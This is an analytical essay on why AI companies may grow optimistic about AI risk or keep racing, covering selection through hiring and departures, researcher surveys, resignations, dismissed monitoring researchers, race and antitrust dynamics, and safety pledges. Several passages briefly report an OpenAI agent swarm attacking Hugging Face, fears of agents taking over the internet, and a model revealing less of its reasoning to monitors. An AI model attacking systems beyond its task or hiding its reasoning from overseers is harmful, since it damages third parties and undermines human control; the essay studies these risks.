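Within a company, staff hear much of the same news and depend on the same decisions. Rival companies match Bénabou's assumptions less well.

AI companies don't see the same evidence, because each keeps many of its test results private. A developer that watches a well-informed competitor continue might reasonably conclude that the competitor's tests came out well. Economists call this herding, and it can lead a whole industry to the same mistake without any wishful thinking. Bénabou deliberately excludes it from his model by giving everyone the same news. So if several AI companies become more optimistic at once, that alone can't show that they are in collective denial.

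In the basic model, the loss from stopping is also the same whatever the others do. In a race, it depends on the others, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race even with a perfectly accurate view of the danger. Bénabou extends his results to cases where members' efforts affect each other's payoffs, but it is then hard to tell from behaviour alone who is in denial.

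The third assumption is that one member's mistakes harm the others. For AI, whether this holds depends on the kind of danger. If one company's chatbot gives customers bad advice, some of them may switch to a competitor, so denial about that sort of risk should not spread between companies. A catastrophe that one company causes would hurt the others too, and so might a serious accident that turned the public or regulators against the whole industry. The model therefore predicts that denial will spread most when companies share the danger, which is also when free-riding matters most.

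Bénabou expects groups whose members can't easily leave to be more prone to denial. An AI researcher can resign, as Robinson and others have done, and then the company's fortunes matter less to her. But she remains as exposed to a global catastrophe as current employees and the public are. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, where one person has little power over an outcome that affects everyone.

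Denial can also spread among rival investors through prices. Bénabou adapts the model to investors who own something that is hard to sell, such as unfinished buildings or shares in a start-up. If demand turns out weak, everyone who keeps investing pushes the eventual price down further. That makes new investment less attractive, but it also increases the loss that a realist must admit on what she already owns. When existing holdings are large enough compared with new ones, the second effect is stronger, and investors go on believing in the boom together. AI companies and their backers could be in this position, but they would be denying a fall in prices, and they would need some further reason to deny a danger to the public.

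The industry as a whole is not denying that AI is dangerous. According to Tom's Hardware, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down the development of the most capable systems, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Financial Express reported that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, the same figure that Evan Hubinger gave when speaking for himself. The disagreement doesn't refute the model, which allows two similar groups to settle on different views of the same facts. This is also a weakness of the model, because seeing one outcome can't confirm a theory that permits either.

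States meet the condition about harm more fully than companies do, because no country can escape the consequences if another loses control of a powerful system. States also have secret intelligence about each other and reasons to sound more confident than they are. Officials and voters can feel dread, but the model applies only if roughly the same people feel the dread and make the decisions. If it applied to states at all, small countries would be in the worker's position. They can do little to affect the great powers but would suffer badly from their mistakes, so they might adopt the great powers' view of the danger. Neither of two great powers would be the other's manager, and each might find the truth harder to face because the other was ignoring it.

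The model's sharpest prediction is that denial should spread when other people's mistakes hurt you and recede when they help you. This doesn't follow from other explanations of shared optimism. Researchers could test it in a laboratory by giving members of small groups the same bad news about a joint investment. A colleague's overconfidence would cost members money in half of the groups and earn them money in the other half. To test the prediction in companies, researchers would need anonymous estimates of the risk from the same staff over several years, including years when the leadership's attitude changed but the evidence did not.

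## Do hiring and departures shape what AI companies believe about risk?

If people who worry about AI risk tend to turn down a company's job offers or resign, its staff will on average think the risk is lower. This is selection, a change in a group's average belief caused by who joins and who leaves, with nobody changing their mind. It can make a company more optimistic without anyone burying a warning or copying a colleague. The optimism is sincere, and every employee may have weighed the evidence carefully.

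### An example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose 1,000 people could work for an AI company. Half put the risk of a catastrophe at 5% and half at 30%. The company attracts 40% of the optimists but only 10% of the worried. Each year 10% of its optimists leave, and 30% of its worried staff. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Put the risk at 5% | Put the risk at 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 | 17.5% |
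| Staff at the start | 200 | 50 | 10.0% |
| Staff after one year | 180 | 35 | 9.1% |
| Staff after two years | 162 | about 25 | 8.3% |

In the five-actor example, an actor that weighted the others' losses a quarter as much as its own would pay for safety if it put the risk at 10% or more. If this company acted on its staff's average belief, it would narrowly choose to pay at the start but decline a year later, with no new evidence.

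Hiring lowers the average by 7.5 points here, and two years of departures lower it by another 1.7. If the company replaces the people who leave with recruits in the original four-to-one mix, the average settles near 6.9%. If it also doubles in size every year, newcomers outnumber the people who leave, and the average settles at about 9.4%.

Pay can add to the effect. Suppose a catastrophe would make the company's shares worthless. A grant of $1 million in shares is then worth $950,000 to a candidate who puts the risk at 5%, and $700,000 to one who puts it at 30%. The offer is therefore more attractive to the first candidate, even if the second has no qualms about the work.

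### Why people overrate what they choose

The economist Eric Van den Steen showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) that people tend to be too optimistic about whatever they have chosen to do, even if their errors are random. Someone who picks the option that looks best to her is likely to pick one she has overrated.

Suppose a researcher has offers from three AI companies, each of which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each of her estimates is equally likely to be ten points too low or ten points too high, so each company's risk looks like either 10% or 30%. She joins the company that looks safest. Seven times in eight, at least one looks like 10%, so on average she puts the risk from her new employer at 12.5% and the risk from each company she turned down at 23.75%.

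If everyone joins the AI company they think is safest, each company fills up with people who think it is safer than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Someone who already thinks the other companies are more dangerous can more easily excuse her work by saying that they will go on regardless. She could correct for this selection effect by trusting her estimate of her own company's safety a little less. The decision-makers in Van den Steen's model don't make this correction, because each is confident in her own view and thinks that people who disagree are mistaken.

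A similar effect influences which projects go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of five laboratories independently has a one in ten chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%. The founders of AI companies are therefore not a fair sample of the people who considered founding one.

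These are mathematical results about a person's overall judgement of a project, and risk is only one part of that judgement. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% may still take the job because she expects enormous benefits, wants the salary or believes a rival would do worse. Selection then fills the company with people who are enthusiastic about the work but no less worried about the risk.

### Leaving or speaking up

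Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why a departure can do more than change an average. People unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Those who care most are often quick to leave, and they would also have complained loudest. Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways had stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers could switch to lorries. In the example, the company loses half of its worried staff in two years, and with them half of the people likely to object in a meeting.

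Departures can also put pressure on companies. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. This pressure only works if the company wants to keep the sort of people who would leave.

Hirschman saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. A researcher who resigns stops building AI but still lives with the consequences. This gives her a reason to stay and argue, which an unhappy railway customer doesn't have. He also saw that people can use this reasoning to persuade themselves that the worse things get, the more important it is to stay.

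### What surveys of researchers show

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 researchers in summer 2024. Only 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. People who expect AI to do harm are unlikely to make a career of it, which would produce this gap. Researchers may also know more about the benefits. Financial stakes in AI companies are a less likely explanation, as 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

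When asked what worried them most, 3% named existential risk. This doesn't tell us how likely they think it is. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which she can already see.

Other surveys have asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was about 5%, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In a similar survey from 2022, the typical answer was also 5%, but it was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Losing control is only one of the ways AI could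 cause such an outcome, so the estimate for it should not be higher. The change in wording seems to have moved the answer by five points, so a gap between employers would have to be larger than that to be convincing.

These surveys are poorly suited to finding such a gap. They recruited people through published papers, so they miss staff who work on unpublished projects. O'Donovan and colleagues sort respondents into universities, firms and the public sector, but their "firms" category groups frontier developers with every other business that does AI research. Even a clear difference between frontier developers and universities wouldn't prove selection, because staff might have become more optimistic after they joined.

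### Who has left since 2024

Departures have left a better public record. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* lists nine people from OpenAI and two from Anthropic who left between February 2024 and September 2026 and publicly criticised their employers or warned about AI. One of the nine left over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October came too late to be included.

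Most of these people said they had lost confidence in how the company was handling the danger, not that the danger was greater than their colleagues thought. Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that OpenAI's leaders would act responsibly when AI reached human level, and Richard Ngo found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world. Such departures leave behind people who trust the company and therefore tend to believe it is already handling the danger well, however serious they think it is.

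Some evidence suggests that the employees who left OpenAI in 2024 had held different views all along. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that four employees who had left by May 2024 appear not to have signed. They include Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about what leavers thought before they left. But the letter was about Altman and the board rather than AI risk, and Leike himself had called on the board to resign.

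The list is biased because it includes only people who gave their reasons publicly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same week as Leike without citing safety. Nobody compiles a similar list of employees who left because they thought their colleagues were too pessimistic about risk.

Some people who leave one developer join another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Coxon made the same move in 2026. When worried people move, the company they leave becomes more optimistic and the one they join less so, while the industry's average stays the same. The industry may still become more dangerous, because if AI safety is a "weakest link" problem, most of the danger comes from the least careful company, which could be the one the worried people left.

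### Jacob Coxon's resignation

After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety and had switched to safety research a week before resigning.

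Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff receive their first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said (quoted in Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so his warning could only have reduced the value of those shares. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, as the securitisation managers' house purchases were for them, though it doesn't make him right. Kokotajlo also gave up shares, to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI.

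Nolan quotes Coxon as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but believe that no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, sincere optimism about the danger is more common at OpenAI, while Anthropic's staff excuse their work by pointing to rivals. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private. That would be strategic optimism, which selection can't explain. All of this comes from one man, who was unusually worried and had already decided to leave.

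Two Anthropic team leaders backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger gave an estimate of more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the example, worried people leave faster, which would make senior staff less concerned. Anthropic's early recruits, who would now be senior, may have joined because they were worried. Senior staff might also see more alarming evidence, or concern about safety might help people win promotion there.

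In the example, suppose the company attracted 40% of the worried candidates and 10% of the optimists. Its average risk estimate would start at 25% and would still be 22.7% after two years, even if worried employees left three times as fast as optimists. Anthropic may have become more pessimistic than the field through hiring alone. Coxon complained that this pessimism had not stopped it from racing.

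### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on monitoring its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. The three wanted companies to preserve models' chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that lets people check what a model is doing. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. A week before the dismissals, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

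OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a note printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the breach of trust went beyond what the three have described, and deny that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company has not published the evidence.

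All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

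Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni said after the Journal's report that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. But the selection effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. A strict confidentiality rule, even fairly applied, falls hardest on the staff who talk most to outside safety groups, and those staff are probably among the most worried about AI risk.

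The direct effect on average belief is tiny. Removing three of the 50 worried people from the example company lowers its average from 10% to 9.8%, and the effect would be smaller at OpenAI, which is much larger. The effect on what staff say could be greater. Korbak said former colleagues had told him that they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, OpenAI's staff may be as worried as before and only sound calmer. New recruits and managers, who hear only what colleagues say, could then sincerely conclude that there is less to worry about.

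The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with outside auditors. So far it hasn't, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so employees can't warn the public through Apollo on their word alone.

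### Worried people who join and stay

Worry about risk can also bring people into AI companies. Aleksander Madry, who once led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, left the company in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful. In October he announced that he was returning to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, because AI had entered a new phase in which safety had to become a central priority (Infobae, *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa*, 2026). His return is an example of selection, but it happened only because he had first changed his mind.

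Others have become more worried without leaving their companies. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

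In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Nearly 400 of them worked at OpenAI, according to the dismissed researchers cited in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. Wang had signed it. So two years after the departures of 2024, OpenAI still employed several hundred people who wanted a way to slow AI development. We can't infer from the total how worried they are, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could sensibly want such tools. Employees who didn't sign may disagree, or may have been busy or cautious.

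Some sceptics stay at AI companies and others leave. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë* reports that the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about Coxon's warning, and some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon thought the fear was exaggerated and short on detail. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a company that does safety research, said the idea was old and that people in AI companies had not discovered it the week before. Jain and the former OpenAI employee had both left large developers, so how far departures change what the remaining staff believe depends on how much more often worried people leave than calmer ones.

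### The records that would settle it

A company could find out by asking everyone to whom it offers a job, including those who decline, for an anonymous estimate of the risk, and then asking its staff once a year and when they leave. A code would link each person's answers. The change in the average over a year is

(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + *n* × (*N* − *S*₁) − *d* × (*D* − *S*₀),

where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the average estimates, at the start and end of the year, of the people who stayed. *D* is the average among those who left and *d* their share of the original staff. *N* is the average among those who joined and *n* their share of the staff at the end.

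In the example company's first year nobody joins and nobody changes their mind, so only the last part, the effect of departures, matters. The 35 people who leave put the risk at 15.7% on average and those who stay put it at 9.1%, so the company's average falls by 0.14 × 6.6, or about 0.9 percentage points. If motivated belief or collective denial caused the fall instead, it would show up in *S*₁ − *S*₀. Honest learning would show up there too, but a company that knew its optimism came from selection would at least know to look at its recruitment.

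No AI company appears to have published such figures. Outsiders could do a cruder check with the July letter. In a year, they could see how many of the signatories they can identify still work for the same company, compared with colleagues of similar rank who didn't sign.

The companies' stock-market listings could provide another test. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Worried employees have a reason to stay until they can sell their shares. If many of them resign soon after they can sell, the money was keeping them there, and the listings will have left the companies with a more optimistic staff.

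## Why do developers who call the danger grave keep building?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so he can't excuse his company's work by saying that the danger is small. Anthropic and OpenAI are both still building, although *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that many of their employees think nobody can safely release the companies' strongest internal models any more, and that some want to stop training new ones.

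Developers who call the danger grave are a problem for any account in which developers neglect safety because they sincerely think the risk is low. But perceived risk is only one factor in whether an actor holds back. In the five-actor example, an actor that counted everyone's losses and put the risk at 10% could refuse to hold back if it thought rivals had a better than 60% chance of undoing the benefit of its restraint. At a risk of 25%, it would have to put that chance above 84%. So a developer who admits the risk is high needs a stronger belief that restraint is futile, or some other reason to keep building.

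### The reasons they give

An article in Down To Earth lists three reasons. Developers think that the benefits outweigh the risks, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and that rivals will build it anyway, so it is better for the "responsible one" to arrive first. All three appear in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026.

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He argues that not building AI would either deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic aims to build carefully and succeed commercially, and so push other companies to compete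 on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act in the world or deceive anyone very well. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the industry must slow down, because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

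He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. In November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments would continue.

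OpenAI's leaders give similar reasons. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they added that OpenAI's pause in September had a "real competitive cost" and that the company has to make such decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing.

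### Are the reasons good ones?

The benefits of AI are a better argument for building it eventually than for building it quickly. If AI would bring benefits worth 100 a year for fifty years, or 5,000 in all, a year's delay would lose 100. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing all the benefits in a catastrophe by more than about two percentage points, even without counting anything else a catastrophe would destroy. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", so on his own estimates the benefits are a reason to delay. People who are seriously ill now might reasonably disagree, since a cure that comes a year late may be no use to them.

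Now that real systems exist, the need to study them also supports slowing down. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. If so, researchers have plenty to do without a stronger model. A developer could reply that the worst dangers will appear only in the next generation, and that today's models are too simple to reveal them. That may be true, but it would be just as true after each later model, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

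Other companies and at least one other country are trying to build the same technology, and nobody doubts that most would carry on if one developer stopped. It is less clear whether they would carry on at the same speed, or how much better things go when the more careful developer takes part.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics think the companies don't believe their own warnings. This would be the reverse of strategic optimism, with developers claiming to see more danger than they do. They might do this because frightening claims about a product advertise its power and may lead to rules that keep smaller competitors out.

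Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings work as advertising, because customers will assume that a technology that could end civilisation can also handle tasks like answering email. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both had trillion-dollar stock-market listings in view when the warnings grew louder. But he doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and says the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

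David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and small competitors can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators are less independent than they look. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister.

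Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Alexander also points to people who quit AI companies and then spoke out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon.

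Alexander also shows that some leaders held these views long before they had a company to promote. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a long recorded discussion about how to keep superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

This is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, since he could hardly have invented it in 2013 to support a share price in 2026. It is weaker evidence about other executives, or about why a company publicises a sincere fear when it does. The survey shows that people can worry about AI without owning shares in AI companies, but Alexander doesn't compare the academics' answers with those of company staff. His third Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't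 worried.

Amodei's proposals also only partly fit the protection theory. Audits would burden small companies more, as Sacks says. But Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would mostly restrict the leaders and might let their followers catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes any broad ban on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for both the ban and the weaker liability.

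### The belief that one's own company makes things safer

Self-interest may affect what a developer believes about its own role even if its fear is sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the idea that the overall risk from AI could be lower with the company than without it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down, who then become more interested in the practice. He also admits that a company leads best from the front, and that being there speeds up the whole field.

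Whether Anthropic's existence lowers the risk therefore depends on the sizes of several effects that nobody has measured. Suppose that the other developers alone would create a 10% risk. A careful newcomer improves their habits, which cuts that risk by a fifth, but it also speeds up the race, which raises what remains by a tenth. Its own models add one percentage point. The total is

10% × 0.8 × 1.1 + 1% = 9.8%,

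so the newcomer makes the world slightly safer. If its good example cuts the risk by 15% instead of 20%, the total is about 10.4%, and the newcomer makes the world more dangerous. (The numbers are invented.) A founder who overrates her own good influence by a quarter or so could thus sincerely reach the wrong answer, and she would have a strong wish to do so. Self-image is the kind of subject on which people in experiments most often judge in their own favour.

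Several companies can hold this belief at once, although they can't all be the most responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that his company is winning the race. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei is "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". The listing went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Someone who thinks that the world is safer with Anthropic in front would see no contradiction between the concern and the IPO, because the money keeps the company in front. Almost any commercial success then counts as a contribution to safety, and it's hard to imagine a business decision that would count against the belief.

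Amodei also believes that good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz comments that "He has to take this position", since nothing else would justify the strategy. This is a reason to be suspicious of Amodei's belief, but it doesn't refute it. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company.

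### What researchers say in private

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on anonymous interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier developers and four who used to. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. One researcher at a frontier company said that its leaders were aware of these worries and encouraged staff to discuss them. These answers are more evidence against the marketing theory, since the interviewees had no audience to impress.

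Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. This difference matters for the claim about rivals, who will soon pass a company that stops if the path is clear. But if the next step needs a rare insight, a leading company that held back might delay the whole field.

The interviewees explained the split in different ways. People inside the companies said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, and that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for industry. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. A start-up founder thought outsiders overrate the chance that companies will keep their best models to themselves, because companies "need to and want to win against each other" and have to raise billions of dollars every year.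 Better information, selection and self-interest could all contribute, and the interviews don't show how much each matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. One researcher alone devised the categories used to sort their answers.

### Did belief in the race grow with the stake?

A developer's belief that they must keep racing would look self-serving if it grew stronger as their stake grew, without new evidence about rivals. Amodei's public statements allow a rough check for this pattern.

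| Date | His position | His view of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Employee of OpenAI | Hopes that the organisations building AI can cooperate |
| January 2026 | Head of Anthropic | Can't slow down, because hostile states are building the same technology at a similar pace |
| September 2026 | Preparing Anthropic's stock-market listing | The industry must slow down together |
| November 2026 | Head of a newly listed company | Stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic delays its next big training run |

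Between 2017 and early 2026 he moved from hoping for cooperation to explaining why he had to keep pace, as the theory predicts. During 2026 his stake became much larger, yet he became more willing to slow down. Greg Brockman also became more willing to slow down. According to an adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017, Brockman answered a plan for cooperation between AI companies by asking "How do we win?" Nine years later he co-signed OpenAI's call for shared limits.

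But the evidence also changed. Far more rivals existed in January 2026 than in 2017, and the Hugging Face attack came between January and September. A company with a comfortable lead also loses less by slowing down. Four statements by one man, all made in public, aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

A better test would ask staff a question with a checkable answer, such as how much a six-month pause at their own company would delay rivals in reaching a certain level of capability. Researchers could compare the answers of employees whose shares are worth millions with those of outside forecasters and of colleagues in similar jobs who joined too late to gain as much. If the wealthier staff expected a shorter delay than the other groups did, and the forecasters turned out to be closer to the truth, that would be good evidence that the wealthier staff's belief in the race was self-serving.

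### What happens when rivals offer to slow

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every company and country joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei replied that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each player would rather race even if he were certain that the other would slow down. What Hassabis described is closer to a problem of trust. Suppose that two developers face these payoffs:

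| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 8 | 4 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so the developer should slow down only if *q* is above two-thirds. If both developers put *q* at 0.6, both race, and each sees the other racing and feels that it was right. The belief that others will keep going is then true, but partly because both acted on it. A bias that lowers each developer's estimate from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to cause this. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the developer would race whatever it believed about its rival, and its talk of wanting to slow down would be insincere.

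An offer from a rival can help tell these situations apart, because it raises *q*. Within a day of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Hassabis and Musk expressed support. But evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify and do not slow anything themselves. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back releases. Eleven weeks later, there was still no new law or real enforcement, according to Axios.

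Antitrust law makes a stronger offer risky. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the exchange was an illegal agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that two former competition officials think companies need no exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees that joint testing is lawful, but warns that a pact between rivals to produce less comes close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Companies therefore have a real excuse for not agreeing on a common speed, but none for refusing to slow down separately. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that a leading company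 can slow down on its own for some weeks.

China has made no comparable offer. Its state newspaper the *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Even so, the belief that China must not be allowed to lead deserves the same scrutiny as the others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't explain how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications and don't think about taking over the world. He is only one observer, and the government may have other plans.

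The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei fears from China. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard stop sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on restricting chips and one sentence on sharing data about accidents with Beijing. If the model is right, a developer who wanted to be able to slow down would put more effort into persuading its rival that the danger is real.

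## Do safety pledges make later carelessness easier?

The companies that keep building more powerful AI have promised several times since 2023 to build it carefully. A public promise might make a company more careful, because breaking it would be embarrassing, but it might also make the company less careful if the people who signed it feel they have already done their share. This would be moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to act badly after doing or promising something good. In an AI company, it could support the belief that safety is already taken care of, which would serve as an excuse for carelessness.

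### Credits and credentials

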